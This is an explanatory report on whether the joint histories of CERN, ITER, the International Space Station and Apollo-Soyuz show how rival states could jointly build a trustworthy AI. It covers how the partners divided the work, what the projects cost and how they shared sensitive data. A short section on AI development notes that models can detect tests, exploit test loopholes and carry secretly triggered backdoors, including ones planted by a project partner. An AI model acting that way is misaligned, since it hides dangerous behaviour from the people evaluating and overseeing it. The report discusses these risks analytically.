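# CERN, ITER and the International Space Station as precedents for an AI built jointly by rival states

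## The three projects and the idea of a jointly built AI

CERN, ITER and the International Space Station (ISS) are large technical projects that groups of states have built, or are still building, together. CERN is a particle physics laboratory, ITER is an experimental fusion reactor and the ISS is a crewed laboratory in orbit. Some of the states involved were rivals when they joined, and some are rivals now. The projects are therefore natural precedents to study when asking whether two rival states, such as the United States and China, could together build an AI system that both would trust.

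Such a system would be most useful where each side doubts the other. Suppose two states sign an arms treaty, and each holds records that would prove its compliance but also expose military secrets. An AI that both trusted could read both sets of records and report only whether each side had complied. Before a negotiation, it could take in each government's private priorities and look for a deal that suits both. Human inspectors and mediators already do this kind of work. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to build checking devices into AI chips, describes it as extremely difficult to find a third party that every major power would trust with inspection, so a jointly built AI would be another candidate for the role.

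Governments are a long way from building an AI jointly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that in September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement does not include any joint design or construction.

### CERN, ITER and the space station

CERN accelerates particles to almost the speed of light and collides them so that physicists can study what comes out. Twelve states founded it: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. They signed the convention in 1953, and the organisation came into being on 29 September 1954, according to CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*. France and Germany had been at war less than ten years before, but none of the founders were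 Cold War rivals. Yugoslavia, the only communist founder, had broken with Moscow in 1948. It ratified the convention in February 1955 and left at the end of 1961, according to the ratification record of the *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation for Nuclear Research* (1953). Poland joined in 1991 and Hungary in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

ITER came out of the Cold War. It is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work as a source of energy on Earth. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas so hot that hydrogen nuclei fuse, and it is still under construction in southern France. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to President Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985, according to ITER's *History*. Fusion was not the main business of the meeting. ITER's *40 years ago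 in Geneva* notes that it came last on a long list in the leaders' joint statement, after subjects ranging from nuclear war to television coverage of sport.

A year later the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community) agreed to design the reactor together. Design work began in 1988 and ended in 2001. China and South Korea joined in 2003 and India in 2005. The seven parties, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union, signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris, and it came into force in October 2007. Of the three projects, only ITER has both the United States and China as full partners.

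The space station began as a Western project. In January 1984 Reagan directed NASA to put a permanently crewed station into orbit and invited "friends and allies" to take part. The phrase is from the partners' later treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Canada, Japan and a group of European states signed up in 1988. Russia joined only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and China has never been a partner. The existing partners invited Russia on 6 December 1993. The White House's *Joint Statement of the Space Station Partnership* (1993) cites Russia's long experience of human spaceflight and the partners' wish to build broad cooperative relations with Moscow. Russia accepted on 17 December, and Deseret News (1993) reported that the agreement had formally ended decades of rivalry.

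### How developers make an AI model

How two states might share the work of building an AI depends on what that work involves. The steps below follow *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, helped guide the report.

The work starts with hardware. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Data centres house the chips and provide the power and networking to run them as one machine. This computing power, known in the field as "compute", is a large part of why developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

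Developers also need data, mostly text, images and code from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and decide how much of each language and subject to keep. This takes a lot of human labour and shapes what the model learns.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. After weeks or months, the weights contain a broad range of patterns and facts. No engineer wrote the weights by hand, and researchers still poorly understand how they produce the model's behavior. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who obtains the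 file can copy it.

Pretraining yields a base model, which developers refine in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of medical scans. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can depend on human preferences or on whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but many more human decisions about how the model should behave.

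Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Deliberate faults are even harder to find. A backdoor, for example, is behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger may never see that behaviour.

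The last step is running the model, which also takes chips, and takes more of them for systems that work through a problem in many steps before answering. By this point the model is part of a larger system, in which filters block some inputs and outputs and other software gives the model tools and memory. Developers keep updating this system after release, so an AI that passed every check when it was finished could behave differently a month later, even if nobody has changed the original weights.

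### What "neutral" means

A neutral AI here means one that both sides accept because neither can secretly steer it and it judges both by the same standard. A system can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other.

Secret steering includes the backdoor and less obvious methods, such as a filter that one side controls or an update that the other side never examined. The condition about a common standard concerns unintentional faults. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI systems tend to do worse in languages other than English, which are scarcer in their training data. If a model with that weakness had to check American and Chinese records against the same treaty, it might catch violations in one set that it would miss in the other. The Chinese government would then have good reason to reject the result, even though no one had cheated.

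Joint ownership does not make an AI neutral, because two governments could hold equal legal title to a model that one of them had trained alone and rigged. Ownership also differs among the precedents. The ITER Organization is a legal body that can hold its own property, while each space station partner owns the parts it supplied. Both arrangements have lasted, but neither would help a partner predict what a model will do.

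Joint construction is more promising, because engineers from both sides would see the work as it happened, but it is still not enough. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) names backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure as one of the dangers of working with a rival, since a partner inside the project has better access than an outsider. Some joint projects also do not aim at neutrality. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a laboratory that would give each country its own version of a common model, which would share power rather than create an umpire. In principle, one state might be able to build a neutral AI alone, if the other could check it thoroughly enough.

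Nobody has asked CERN, ITER or the International Space Station to rule on whether a member broke a promise. The projects can offer evidence about how rivals build a complicated thing together, but evidence about whether rivals would accept a jointly built AI's verdicts has to come from elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues mention one small example, the Open Skies Treaty, under which states made unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory with standardised sensors. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty, but for years they accepted the sensors' readings because they had been able to inspect the equipment.

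### What makes a precedent useful

A past project's value as a precedent depends on whether its partners were real rivals, whether its technology was sensitive, and whether each partner needed the others.

Rivalry matters because friendly states can leave out safeguards that rivals would insist on. CERN is the weakest of the three precedents by this measure, although many people call for a "CERN for AI", a label that covers several quite different plans. ITER is a strong precedent because its founders included two hostile superpowers, and the United States, China and Russia are all members today.

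The station is a mixed precedent. When the United States invited Russia to join in 1993, Russia was a former rival that had run out of money. According to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), an assessment that NASA commissioned, Washington wanted more than a better station. It hoped to keep Russian engineers in civilian work, so that they would not sell missile skills abroad, and to give Russian firms a reason to respect non-proliferation rules. It also wanted to bring hard currency into the Russian economy and show support for President Boris Yeltsin. Leon Fuerth, one of the architects of the invitation, called it a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". Neither the United States nor China would enter an AI project in such trouble, so the 1993 bargain is a poor guide to one they might make. The years since 2022, in which the station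 has kept flying while relations between Moscow and Washington collapsed, are a better guide.

Of the three projects, the space station is the strongest precedent for sharing sensitive technology. The two Russian companies with most to gain from it, Energia and Khrunichev, also made military spacecraft and missile parts, so American engineers worked beside suppliers to forces their own country had spent decades preparing to fight. ITER's technology is less sensitive, though its founding agreement provides for members to propose items for international export-control lists, which cover goods and knowledge that states restrict from going abroad. CERN does basic physics and publishes its results. A capable AI model would be about as sensitive as the station's technology, and perhaps more so. The abilities that let a model analyse a treaty partner's software could also help it find weaknesses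 to attack, and all of them can be copied in a single file.

Dependence gives partners a reason to stay when they quarrel. Under the space station's treaty, the United States and Russia are together responsible for the parts that "serve as the foundation" for everything else. The American side also came to need Russia politically. In June 1993 the House of Representatives kept the station's funding by 216 votes to 215; a year later, with Russia taking part, the margin was more than a hundred, according to Logsdon and Millar. ITER's members depend on one another because each supplies components for the same machine. CERN's founders were less dependent on one another, and the laboratory carried on when Yugoslavia left.

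This last condition, mutual dependence, would be the hardest for an AI project to meet. Bucknall and colleagues class the station and ITER as cases in which rivals pooled money and skill because the job was too big for any one of them. American and Chinese developers, however, already train leading models without needing each other's help. Neither country can build alone a system that the other would believe, so any mutual dependence in a joint AI would have to come from that need. None of the three projects has tested whether so abstract a need can hold partners together as well as shared equipment, such as an airlock, does.

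All three projects also got past the planning stage, so as a sample they overstate how often rivals succeed at building something together. Other joint projects between rivals have failed. After President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in 1973 to cooperate on fusion, scientists from both blocs began work on INTOR, a reactor much like ITER in concept. Teams met in Vienna two to four times a year under a steering group, and were organised much more loosely than ITER would be. According to ITER, INTOR never reached the actual design phase, and ITER absorbed it in 1987.

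## How the work was divided

The partners in the space station, ITER and CERN divided the work in different ways. On the station, each partner supplies different parts, and the station depends on most of them. At ITER, several partners often make the same kind of part. CERN's member states pay cash into a common laboratory, which designs its own accelerators and buys what it needs. INTOR, the earlier fusion project, ended before anyone had to decide which country would build which part of the machine.

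### The space station: different parts from each partner

After Russia joined, the partners replaced their 1988 treaty with the *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (Tractatenblad, 1998). An annex lists what each partner must supply. Russia provides a service module, research modules, and spacecraft that resupply the station and raise its orbit. The United States provides laboratories, living quarters and supply flights. Europe and Japan each provide a laboratory and supply craft, and Canada provides robotic equipment for servicing the station.

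Each partner in the International Space Station designs its own elements, owns them in orbit and must keep them working. It also registers them as space objects and keeps legal jurisdiction over them, so the Russian service module remains under Russian jurisdiction even when an American astronaut is inside it. No partner may transfer an element to an outsider unless the others agree.

Partners earn the right to use the station by supplying parts of it. The treaty distinguishes "user elements", such as laboratories, from "infrastructure elements", such as Canada's robotic equipment. A partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to the partners whose infrastructure supports it. Canada supplied no laboratory, so it gets its research time this way. Partners can also sell or barter their shares, and they have traded hardware. Europe built two connecting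 modules for NASA in return for the launch of its laboratory on the space shuttle.

The division of work on the International Space Station limits how much the partners have to agree on. The United States, as lead partner, is responsible for making the station work as a whole. Each of the other partners may decide alone on design questions that affect only its own elements, unless the agreed programme documents already cover them. Most of the joint engineering therefore concerns the interfaces, where one partner's module docks with another's and the two exchange air, power and data.

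Russian space leaders first suggested merging the US and Russian station programmes, according to Logsdon and Millar. The two sides divided the work on the International Space Station largely based on what each already had. Russia's service module, for example, came from Mir-2, a planned successor to the Soviet station Mir, as RussianSpaceWeb describes.

### Russian engines and American power

The station steadily loses height and needs regular pushes to stay in orbit. It must also point in the right direction and occasionally avoid debris. NASA's *The International Space Station*, updated in July 2024, attributes the propulsion for these jobs to Russia. American gyroscopes, which are heavy spinning wheels, hold the station steady from day to day without using fuel. Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits or when a spacecraft docks. The Russian segment in turn receives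 power from American solar arrays, and American satellites carry most of the station's communications.

NASA concludes that neither the American nor the Russian segment can operate independently. Only American astronauts are trained to deal fully with failures in the American segment, and only Russian cosmonauts with failures in the Russian one. The dependence is not quite total, because each segment has its own life support. The two systems work differently, so a single design fault is less likely to disable both. By 2024 an American cargo craft, Cygnus, could also give the station small pushes to raise its orbit, although it relied on the Russian segment to keep the station pointing the right way. SpaceX's Dragon has since raised the orbit too.

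NASA had expected Russia's entry to cut the remaining cost of the station from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion, mainly because the partners would finish assembly 15 months sooner. In *Space Station* (1994), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found no net saving. It estimated that Russian participation would remove $0.5 billion of costs from the station programme and add $0.9 billion. The additions included a fourth solar array, practice missions to Mir and the work of fitting the two countries' systems together. About $0.1 billion of the added cost was mostly for activities NASA would need if Russia dropped out.

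GAO found at least another $1.4 billion in costs elsewhere in NASA's budget. Some of it arose because the partners tilted the station's planned orbit from 28.8 to 51.6 degrees from the equator so that they could use Russian launchers. The change reduced the shuttle's cargo capacity by about 13,000 pounds (5,900 kilograms) per flight. Over half of the $1.4 billion was for two extra shuttle flights, which GAO counted at the average cost of a flight, $373 million. NASA objected that an additional flight cost only about $40 million in fuel and other expendable items, and that none of the $1.4 billion belonged in the comparison. Even if NASA was right on both points, the $0.4 billion increase within the station programme remained.

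Michigan Public (2022) reported a different view, that NASA saved money by depending entirely on Russia for certain functions. Both can be true, because GAO compared the partnership with an earlier design in which NASA would have bought several major items from Russia anyway, including a propulsion module. GAO did not consider a station whose propulsion the United States had developed alone.

### Zarya and Zvezda

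The station's first module, Zarya, was an exception to the rule that each partner pays for what it builds. The Khrunichev company in Moscow built it under a subcontract from Boeing, NASA paid for it, and a Russian Proton rocket launched it on 20 November 1998, according to NASA's *Zarya Module*. The United States owned the module, which provided the station's first propulsion and guidance.

Russia was supposed to pay for the next Russian module, Zvezda, itself. This service module, promised in the treaty, contained the station's first living quarters and life support, along with the engines and flight controls. The station could not have a permanent crew without it. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment had warned about this kind of dependence in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995). In other joint space projects, NASA had kept Russian hardware off the "critical path", the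 chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project. Russian hardware was on the station's critical path, and the United States had little money to make up for a failure.

In autumn 1996 Russia told NASA that Zvezda would miss its April 1998 launch date for lack of money. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) puts the cost of NASA's response plan at about $1.2 billion. NASA ordered a stopgap, the Interim Control Module, from the US Naval Research Laboratory and had Zarya modified, for about $261 million. It also planned a permanent American propulsion module, changes to the shuttle and extra cargo carriers, for about $730 million. To help Russia finish Zvezda, NASA paid the Russian Space Agency $60 million in 1998 and received 4,000 hours of Russian crew time for American research, plus storage space in the Russian segment. It planned to pay another $100 million in 1999.

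Zvezda joined the station in July 2000, more than two years late. Two weeks later a Russian Progress cargo craft refuelled it. NASA put its unfinished stopgap module into storage that October and cancelled the permanent propulsion module in March 2001.

According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Space Station Propulsion Module* (2001), Boeing's cost estimate for the permanent module rose from $331 million to $744 million in 18 months. NASA spent $97 million and 19 months on a first design before finding it unacceptable. The second design would not have fully replaced Zvezda either. Zvezda already occupied the back of the station, the best place for engines, so the American module would have gone on the front, and the whole station would have had to turn round before using it. The module would also have returned to Earth for maintenance, leaving gaps of six months.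 The report noted that NASA could instead buy Progress craft from Russia, each carrying two tonnes of propellant, for perhaps $20 million to $30 million including launch.

Paying Russia was therefore much cheaper than replacing it. This was possible because Russia wanted to deliver but lacked the money. Khrunichev had built Zarya with American funding and got it into orbit 20 months before Zvezda, which also suggests that money was the main obstacle, though Zvezda was the more complicated module. Buying more Progress craft would not help if a partner withheld a part for political reasons.

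The station's overruns also had causes other than Russia. By August 1999 Boeing expected to exceed its main contract by $986 million, and GAO reported growing costs in NASA's own science and operations work.

### ITER: the same part from several partners

ITER's partners also contribute mostly finished parts and little money, but a single organisation owns the machine the parts go into. Europe, as host, covers 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six partners cover 9.1 per cent each, according to NEI Magazine.

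Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, each partner contributes through a "Domestic Agency", a body set up or chosen for the purpose. The central ITER Organization and the agency sign a procurement arrangement for a work package, such as a set of magnets. ITER provides detailed drawings for some packages, but for others it states only what the part must do, and the agency's engineers design it. The agency then hires manufacturers, usually in its own country, and supervises them. ITER's engineers check the finished part and fit it into the machine.

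ITER's partners needed a way to compare a magnet made in Japan with a building in France or a power supply made in China. Wages, prices and exchange rates differ, so the same part could cost twice as much in one country as in another. The partners therefore use an artificial currency, the ITER Unit of Account, worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices. Each package of work has a value in these units, fixed in advance, and a partner receives that credit when it delivers, whatever the work actually costs.

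This makes each partner responsible for its own overruns, so none has to pay for another's inefficiency. It also makes design changes harder, because solving a problem in one partner's component may require another partner to rework its own at its own expense. The ITER Council, on which all the partners sit, can move a package from one partner to another if the partners concerned consent and the overall shares stay the same. Changing the shares requires unanimity.

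ITER's partners assigned some components to a single partner and divided several others. The United States is responsible for the large magnet at the centre of the machine. South Korea built four of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, and Europe built the other five. Europe and Japan both made the D-shaped magnets that surround the vessel, and six of the seven partners produced superconducting cable for those magnets.

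The main reason is that the partners joined ITER partly to learn how to build fusion power stations of their own, and a country that had made only the cooling pipes would be badly prepared to do so. The agreement gives every partner access to the scientific results, but manufacturing skills, such as welding a vacuum vessel, come mostly from doing the work.

Splitting the order means that several countries pay for special tools, trial pieces and tests that one manufacturer could have used for all of it. Components made to the same drawings in different factories must also fit together. Each sector, its magnets and a heat shield form a module weighing about 1,400 tonnes, which a crane lowers into place. When ITER's engineers installed the seventh of the nine modules between two already in position, they had five centimetres to spare on either side, according to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026),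 a Chinese news report.

Duplication can also delay a project, because assembly has to wait for the slowest maker. Europe finished its last vacuum vessel sector only in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026), after South Korea had completed all of its own. But a second maker can also take over work when the first falls behind, as South Korea did with two of the seven sectors Europe was originally going to build. NASA had no second supplier for Zvezda.

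### What ITER has cost

When the partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected the machine to start running in 2016 and to cost about €5 billion to build. By 2016 they had moved the start to 2025. In 2024 ITER's management proposed a new schedule, with more testing of parts before assembly and fewer separate stages. The first fusion experiments would start in 2035 and use deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. Experiments with a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which would produce large amounts of power, would follow in 2039. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, put the additional cost at about €5 billion.

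The 2025 and 2035 dates are not strictly comparable. The 2025 start was to be a brief test of an incomplete machine, and the 2024 plan skips that test so that engineers can finish more of the machine first. The delay from the original date of 2016 is still nearly two decades.

Progress has since improved. In November 2025, ITER (2025) reported that work was slightly ahead of the 2024 schedule and costing less than planned. A year later, when the seventh module was in place, assembly was six months ahead of schedule, and 观察者网 reported that the last two modules were expected in the second quarter of 2027.

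The full cost is harder to establish, because each government pays its own manufacturers and the project's unit of account does not show what they charge. The clearest recent figure is the European Court of Auditors' October 2025 estimate of Europe's contribution, which rose by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Dividing that by Europe's share gives about €57 billion for the whole project, but this rests on the doubtful assumption that a part costs as much to make in China or India as in Europe. Russia's representative, Viktor Ilgisonis, said that every partner's obligations had grown substantially, according to EnergyLand's *Реализация проекта ИТЭР опережает график*, a Russian report on the Council's June 2026 meeting.

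The totals do not show how much of this is due to duplicated parts. ITER is the first machine of its kind, and its builders have had to satisfy a French nuclear regulator and repair faulty components. It would probably have been late even if each part had come from a single maker.

### CERN: cash for a common laboratory

CERN's founding convention requires each member state to contribute money according to its national income, and no state has to pay more than a quarter of the total. CERN's own staff, who come from all the member states, design the accelerators and order the parts from industry, so the members have never had to divide the work of building an accelerator among themselves.

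At CERN, a single organisation decides the machine's design and can change it without renegotiating a work package with a government. It can also choose a cheaper or better supplier, within limits. Governments notice when they pay more into CERN than their companies earn from it, and CERN's purchasing rules give some preference to firms from countries that have received little. If a member leaves, the laboratory loses income and some colleagues, but the member does not take an essential part of the machine with it.

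The cash model covers mainly the accelerators. The detectors, the large instruments that record the collisions, are built more the way ITER is. Universities and institutes from dozens of countries form a collaboration, each builds a piece, and their national funding bodies pay most of the cost. Non-member states have taken part in the same way. In 1997 the United States agreed to provide $531 million for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre accelerator, with $331 million for detectors and $200 million for the accelerator. Russia's Budker Institute in Novosibirsk built magnets for the lines that carry particles into the LHC.

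CERN had made a bargain of this kind with Moscow during the Cold War. In 1967 Soviet physicists were completing an accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, with more than twice the energy of CERN's largest. It would be the most powerful in the world for a few years, and Western European physicists wanted to use it. CERN agreed to supply a system for extracting the beam from the ring in short bursts and equipment for sorting the extracted particles by type. In return, physicists from CERN's member states could run experiments there with Soviet colleagues.

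The exchange required very little integration. The Soviet Union did not join CERN, and CERN had no part in running the Soviet laboratory. The Western equipment made the Soviet accelerator more useful, but the accelerator could run without it. If the arrangement had collapsed, CERN would have lost some hardware and its physicists would have lost access to the beam, but each side would still have had a working accelerator. Such an exchange is an easy way for rivals who are unsure of each other to start, though it involves much less cooperation than building a machine together.

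### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares the arrangements, but none of the projects follows a single one throughout. The station has two life support systems, some ITER parts have only one maker, and CERN's detectors come from many countries.

| | Different parts (space station) | Duplicated parts (ITER) | Common laboratory (CERN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Little duplication, but a substitute for a missing part is expensive | Several partners pay for the same tools and tests | One buyer can order from the best supplier, within limits |
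| **Speed** | One late essential part holds up everything | The slowest maker holds up assembly, though another can take over its work | One management sets the schedule |
| **Learning** | Each partner learns mainly about its own parts | Several partners learn to make the same technology | Staff from every member learn; firms learn only if they win contracts |
| **Dependence** | High | Lower where a part has a second maker | Low for ordinary members, higher for the host and the largest payers |

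The common laboratory kept closest to its schedule, but the comparison is rough. CERN once aimed to start the LHC in 2005 and first sent a beam round it in September 2008. The station's partners planned in 1994 to complete assembly in June 2002 and finished in 2011, partly because the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 grounded the American fleet. ITER is the furthest behind schedule. But CERN had been building accelerators for four decades when it started on the LHC, while nobody had built a fusion reactor of ITER's size. This difference in experience may explain as much of the gap in delays as the division of work does.

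A partner that learns to make the other side's parts depends less on the other side. ITER's partners accepted this weaker dependence because they wanted the knowledge, and because each still needed the others to help pay for a machine of that size. The station's partners mostly accepted dependence so that they had fewer systems to build. Learning would be worth more for an AI that each side has to trust than it was on the station, because engineers who have built a component know better where someone could hide a fault in it.

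States also find it easier to depend on friends than on rivals. Canada's robotic equipment is essential to the station, so the 1998 treaty obliges Canada, if it withdraws, to give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and tools needed to keep the equipment running. The treaty places no similar obligation on Russia, although the station relies on Russian engines to stay in orbit.

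## What each partner kept from the others

Partners in the space station seldom need as much design knowledge from a partner that stays as Canada would have to hand over if it left. An engineer connecting a module to the rest of the station needs to know its size and weight, where the bolts and cables go, how much power it draws and how it might fail. If tests show that the module works, the engineer doesn't need the maker's welding methods or factory drawings, so a partner can supply a working part without teaching the others to make one. American and Soviet engineers worked this way in the early 1970s, when their countries had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other.

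### The Apollo-Soyuz docking ring

An American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit on 17 July 1975. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978) describes the flight as a first step towards docking equipment that later crews could use for routine visits and rescues. The book covers mainly the American side, because NASA commissioned it and Ezell and Ezell had little access to Soviet engineers.

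The existing American and Soviet docking systems did not suit a pair of rivals. A probe on one spacecraft went into a cone on the other, so the two sides would have had to decide who carried which and alter their spacecraft to match. Neither side wanted the passive role of carrying the cone. Soviet engineers rejected an early plan to dock with Skylab, the American space station. According to Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, they thought the redesign would require them to share sensitive details of their own systems, perhaps without getting the same in return.

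The engineers settled on a ring that could work the same way on both craft, so either could take the active role while the other kept its ring still. Each ring had three blunt guides that slid between the guides on the opposite ring and lined the two up. Latches on the active ring then caught the other ring while shock absorbers took up the impact. A winch pulled the active ring back in, and stronger latches locked the ships together.

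The shock absorbers were the hardest part to agree on. The Americans wanted four guides and eight hydraulic absorbers. A hydraulic absorber was most likely to fail by leaking and collapsing, and with eight of them, one collapse would matter less. The Soviet absorbers were electromechanical and more likely to jam, so Soviet engineers wanted as few as possible. The American designer Caldwell Johnson accepted the Soviet layout as the starting point because his side had invested little in its own. But *The Partnership* recounts that each country could still design its own shock absorbers as long as they absorbed the required force, and the Americans stayed with hydraulics while the Soviets kept electromechanical devices.

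So neither side had to teach the other how to build a shock absorber, though each had to explain how its own was likely to fail. They shared more about the parts that touched, and both rings used American-designed capture latches and Soviet-designed locking latches.

In the spring of 1972 a four-man Soviet delegation went to Houston, where engineers from both countries drew these parts together on four sheets of paper. The sheets became part of the project's formal interface document. *The Partnership* records five later updates, which made only minor refinements and added the permitted margins of error. Each country then developed its docking system separately to these shared specifications, according to a mission description in the Ford Library.

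The exchange was larger than the four sheets of drawings suggest. After a meeting in Moscow, Johnson wrote that each side would need a "vast amount of technical detail data" from the other, including performance analyses, to understand the equipment it was connecting to. He thought that letters and occasional meetings would be too slow, and that the main designers had to meet often and have the authority to settle technical questions on the spot.

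Safety required further disclosures. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen and Soyuz's held a mixture closer to ordinary air, so crews could not move directly between them. According to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report*, the two spacecraft needed only minor modifications, but the Americans built a new docking module to serve as an airlock. The Apollo Explorer website's record of the joint meetings shows that Soviet engineers described changes to Soyuz's air-renewal system. Soviet cameras and flight clothing also needed fire-safety certification before cosmonauts could take them into Apollo.

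The Soviet Union had to discuss its failures too. When a Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, three months before the joint flight, NASA needed to know whether the same fault could endanger its crew. *The Partnership* cites a four-page account of the failure that NASA sent to Senator William Proxmire, the mission's main critic in Congress. NASA was satisfied that the fault would not recur in July and noted that an updated group of boosters had already flown ten times.

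Moscow still kept most of its space industry hidden. The engineers who built Soyuz worked inside the secret military-industrial complex, so NASA dealt officially with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which did not develop spacecraft. The Soviet side also built a new test site for the project, away from its secret ones. Jenks compares the academy to the docking mechanism because it connected NASA to an industry that NASA could not enter directly.

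### American fears of a giveaway

Some Americans thought the project gave Soviet engineers an easy way to acquire American technology. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's Johnson Space Center, rejected the charge in his foreword to Ezell and Ezell's book. He argued that technical journals already described NASA's systems in detail, and that nobody could build an Apollo "merely by reading a book or visiting a factory" because it took years of small steps and many experienced people.

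Kraft had an interest in defending a mission his own centre ran, but the CIA had reached a similar view. The CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975) records a closed meeting with senators six weeks before the launch. Senator Walter Huddleston asked whether the United States would lose classified technology. Carl Duckett, the agency's head of science and technology, replied that NASA was taking all necessary precautions. He expected the Soviet Union to gain little, because so much about Apollo was already public, and thought its main benefit would be seeing how the Americans trained their crews. He also expected the United States to gain very little technically. Proxmire still opposed the mission, believing that it put astronauts at undue risk and that the Soviet Union would gain more from it.

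Ten years later, specialists still disagreed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) reports that some observers thought the Soviets had obtained valuable information about command and control and seen how Americans managed very complex systems. But it also cites a 1980 Congressional Research Service study that found "no evidence to date of any harmful effects" from a technological giveaway to either country.

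That finding carries some weight, since a copied device might have turned up in the five years that had passed. Lessons in management would be much harder to detect. Duckett and the critics both pointed to working methods, which people pick up by spending time together. Visiting engineers can notice how their hosts run a project even when the drawings and interfaces conceal the inside of a machine.

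### Article 19 of the space station treaty

The space station's partners needed rules to cover far more exchanges over several decades. They put these rules in Article 19 of the 1998 treaty, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*.

The article first requires each partner to transfer, through its space agency, the technical data and goods needed to meet that partner's responsibilities to the project. Both parties to a transfer must consider it necessary, so a reluctant supplier can argue that a request goes too far. The duty doesn't cover exchanges between private companies. For these, the partners promise only to make their best efforts to process requests quickly.

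Partners normally share the data needed for interfaces, integration and safety without restriction. For instance, a partner cannot treat the dimensions of a docking port as a trade secret if another partner's spacecraft has to dock there.

These purposes sometimes require more sensitive material, such as detailed designs, manufacturing data or the associated software. An engineer investigating a cracked valve may need to know how the maker cast it. The supplier must still provide the data, but may mark them for protection if its government controls their export or a company owns them. The marking can allow only the receiving agency and its contractors to use the data, and only for work on the station. Any other user or use then requires the supplier's written permission.

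Classified data and goods are transferred only if both parties agree. The supplying state can insist on a separate security agreement first. It can also refuse if the receiving state has no way to keep patent applications containing classified information secret. The receiver must protect the material at least as strictly as the supplier does.

National law overrides all of this, because no partner has to make a transfer that would break its own laws. A government can therefore reduce what it owes the other partners by tightening its export rules, without renegotiating the treaty.

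The receiving state must make its agency and contractors obey the markings, and its obligations continue if it withdraws from the treaty. But a country that leaves keeps the knowledge it gained, and Article 19 gives the other partners no right to inspect how that knowledge is used. The information can also reach many people because, unless the supplier specifies otherwise, anything sent to the European Space Agency counts as sent to every European partner state and to the agency's station contractors.

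### NASA's export controls in practice

The United States had to apply these rules to a partner whose space companies also worked for the Russian military. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that NASA had no formal export-control policy when the station programme began in 1984, or when the Western partners signed up in 1988. NASA started work on a control plan that covered licensing for the station only after Russia joined. In November 1999, more than five years later, the plan was still a draft, although staff were supposed to follow it.

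The US Commerce Department issues the licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, and the State Department issues those for goods on the US Munitions List. Between April 1995 and May 1999 Commerce granted NASA nine individual licences for the station, six for exports to Russia, two for Italy and one for Germany. The Russian licences covered electronics, including memory chips and the computers that pass commands and data around the station. Some were for prototypes and test equipment, which let engineers check a connection without seeing the maker's factory drawings. Many simpler items needed no licence. In 1998, for example, NASA sent Russia a laser bar code reader and Canada a foot restraint for spacewalks.

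Commerce also gave NASA a general licence in 1996 so it would not have to apply separately for each export. NASA used it once, to try out the procedure on a power system it sent to Japan and got back within 30 days. Officials found it easier to keep applying for individual licences than to update the general one.

The State Department issued no export licences for the station, but at least one shipment should have had one. In January 1997 NASA sent Russia electronic parts built to withstand radiation, without realising that they were on the Munitions List. The manufacturer had classified them wrongly, and a supplier, NASA's contractor and NASA each accepted the classification without checking it. NASA discovered the error about 18 months later, when an American company affiliated with a Russian one applied to export the same parts for use on Mir.

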